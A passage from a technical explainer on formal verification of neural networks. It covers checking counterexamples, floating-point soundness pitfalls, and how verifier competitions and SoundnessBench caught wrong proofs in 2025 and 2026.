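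An inconclusive run may still prove something useful. Suppose a verifier shows that the car's r always lies between −1.4 and 1.4. This range is too wide for the required limit of 1.25, which assumes that the wind can change by up to 1 unit per step. If the wind changes by at most 0.8, the limit becomes 3 − 0.8 − 0.75 = 1.45, and the same result proves that the car stays on the road.

Similarly, a verifier that splits the input region into pieces may have proved the property for most of the region before running out of time. Those proofs still hold, and the engineer can then examine the remaining pieces more closely or keep the system from operating there.

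### Replaying a counterexample

A user can check a counterexample by running its input through the original network, in the software that will run the network in practice. The counterexample is valid if the input is in the allowed region and the output violates the property.

Agate shows why replaying counterexamples is necessary. A late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples made them invalid, and the tool received 955 penalties. Replaying a few counterexamples would have revealed the problem.

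Replaying a counterexample does not always show whether it is real, because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The difference comes from rounding, so it matters only when the output is very close to the limit set by the property.

Rounding can also invalidate a counterexample by moving its input just outside the allowed region, since gradient search often pushes inputs to the edge. If the output violates the property by a wide margin, the user can move the input slightly inwards and run the network again. The new input will usually be a valid counterexample because the network's output changes continuously.

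### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Rounding can also invalidate a proof if the verifier works with real numbers but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues made this difference explicit with the number types in VNN-LIB 2.0, and Kai Jia and Martin Rinard have studied how it can make verification unsound.

A network with one hidden neuron is enough to show the problem:

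f(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

Suppose a network computes f(x) by adding 100,000,000 to x and then subtracting 100,000,000. With real numbers, f(x) = x for every x between 0 and 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000. The output is then 0 for every x in the range, and the property is false for the network as it runs.

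Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but these errors matter when a property holds only narrowly. One precaution is to prove a slightly stricter bound than necessary, for example that the car's r stays within 1.24 instead of 1.25. This leaves a margin of 0.01 for rounding, which is ample for most small networks, but it doesn't prove that the rounding errors stay within that margin.

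For a stronger guarantee, the verifier must include rounding error in its bounds, as DeepZ does by rounding outwards. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU without GPU acceleration. Users may therefore have to give up some speed for this guarantee.

Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculations. A checker that uses exact fractions will catch these errors. But if the proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, exact checking does not account for rounding in the network itself.

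### Testing the verifier

A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample because it provides no single input to run through the network. If no tool can find a counterexample, a wrong "unsatisfiable" result can go unnoticed.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for this with networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and right answers almost everywhere else. The property is therefore false, but a gradient search is unlikely to find a counterexample, so the verifier has to go on to its proof method. Any proof it then reports is wrong. The benchmark's 206 hidden counterexamples revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

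The 2025 competition used 50 instances of this kind, and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to all of them. NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples but reported the property as proved in 12 other cases, and CORA reported 18 proofs and no counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team had built the benchmark, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how its search compares with others. The 30 proofs reported by NeuralSAT and CORA are more important, because each contradicts a counterexample reported by α,β-CROWN.

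Whether those verdicts counted as wrong depended on a detail of the scoring. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results, one that checked counterexamples exactly and one that allowed an error of 0.000001. The number of incorrect results changed considerably:

| Verifier | Exact check | Error of 0.000001 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
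| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Every tool had the same number of accepted counterexamples in both sets, but the sets differed in which counterexamples could overturn another tool's proof. The number of overturned proofs rose by 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA, exactly as many as each had reported on SoundnessBench. The counterexamples to those properties were evidently so close to a limit that rounding could decide whether they were valid. The verdicts are therefore less damning than a proof of something plainly false, but a user should not rely on them.

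The same change moved NNV from first place to last on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 200 photographs. NNV had reported 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 29 of the 200 properties, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. This may be because NNV includes a statistical method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. A user who wants a proof has to check which method produced the verdict.

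For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rule so that a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses a limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample can't invalidate another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore both score with contradictory answers. On the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and found counterexamples to the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. At least one property was therefore reported as both proved and disproved, and no tool was penalized.

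The new version of SoundnessBench mixes true and false properties, so the correct answer is no longer always a counterexample. Vibecheck, PyRAT and CORA received no penalties on it, α,β-CROWN received one, and NeuralSAT received eight.

Some wrong proofs could still go undetected in the competition. On the 2026 benchmark of vision transformers, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, in about a second each. α,β-CROWN, the next best tool, proved 123. The benchmark's developers had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 verdicts therefore had almost no chance of being contradicted, and it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its method may be much better, but these verdicts need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

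Users can test a verifier themselves by giving it a property they know is false. For example, the two-neuron car network's output reaches 9.75 in one corner of the input range, so the claim that it never exceeds 9.7 is false. The verifier's gradient search should be off for this test, because it would probably find that corner at once, and the part of the program that produces proofs would then never run.
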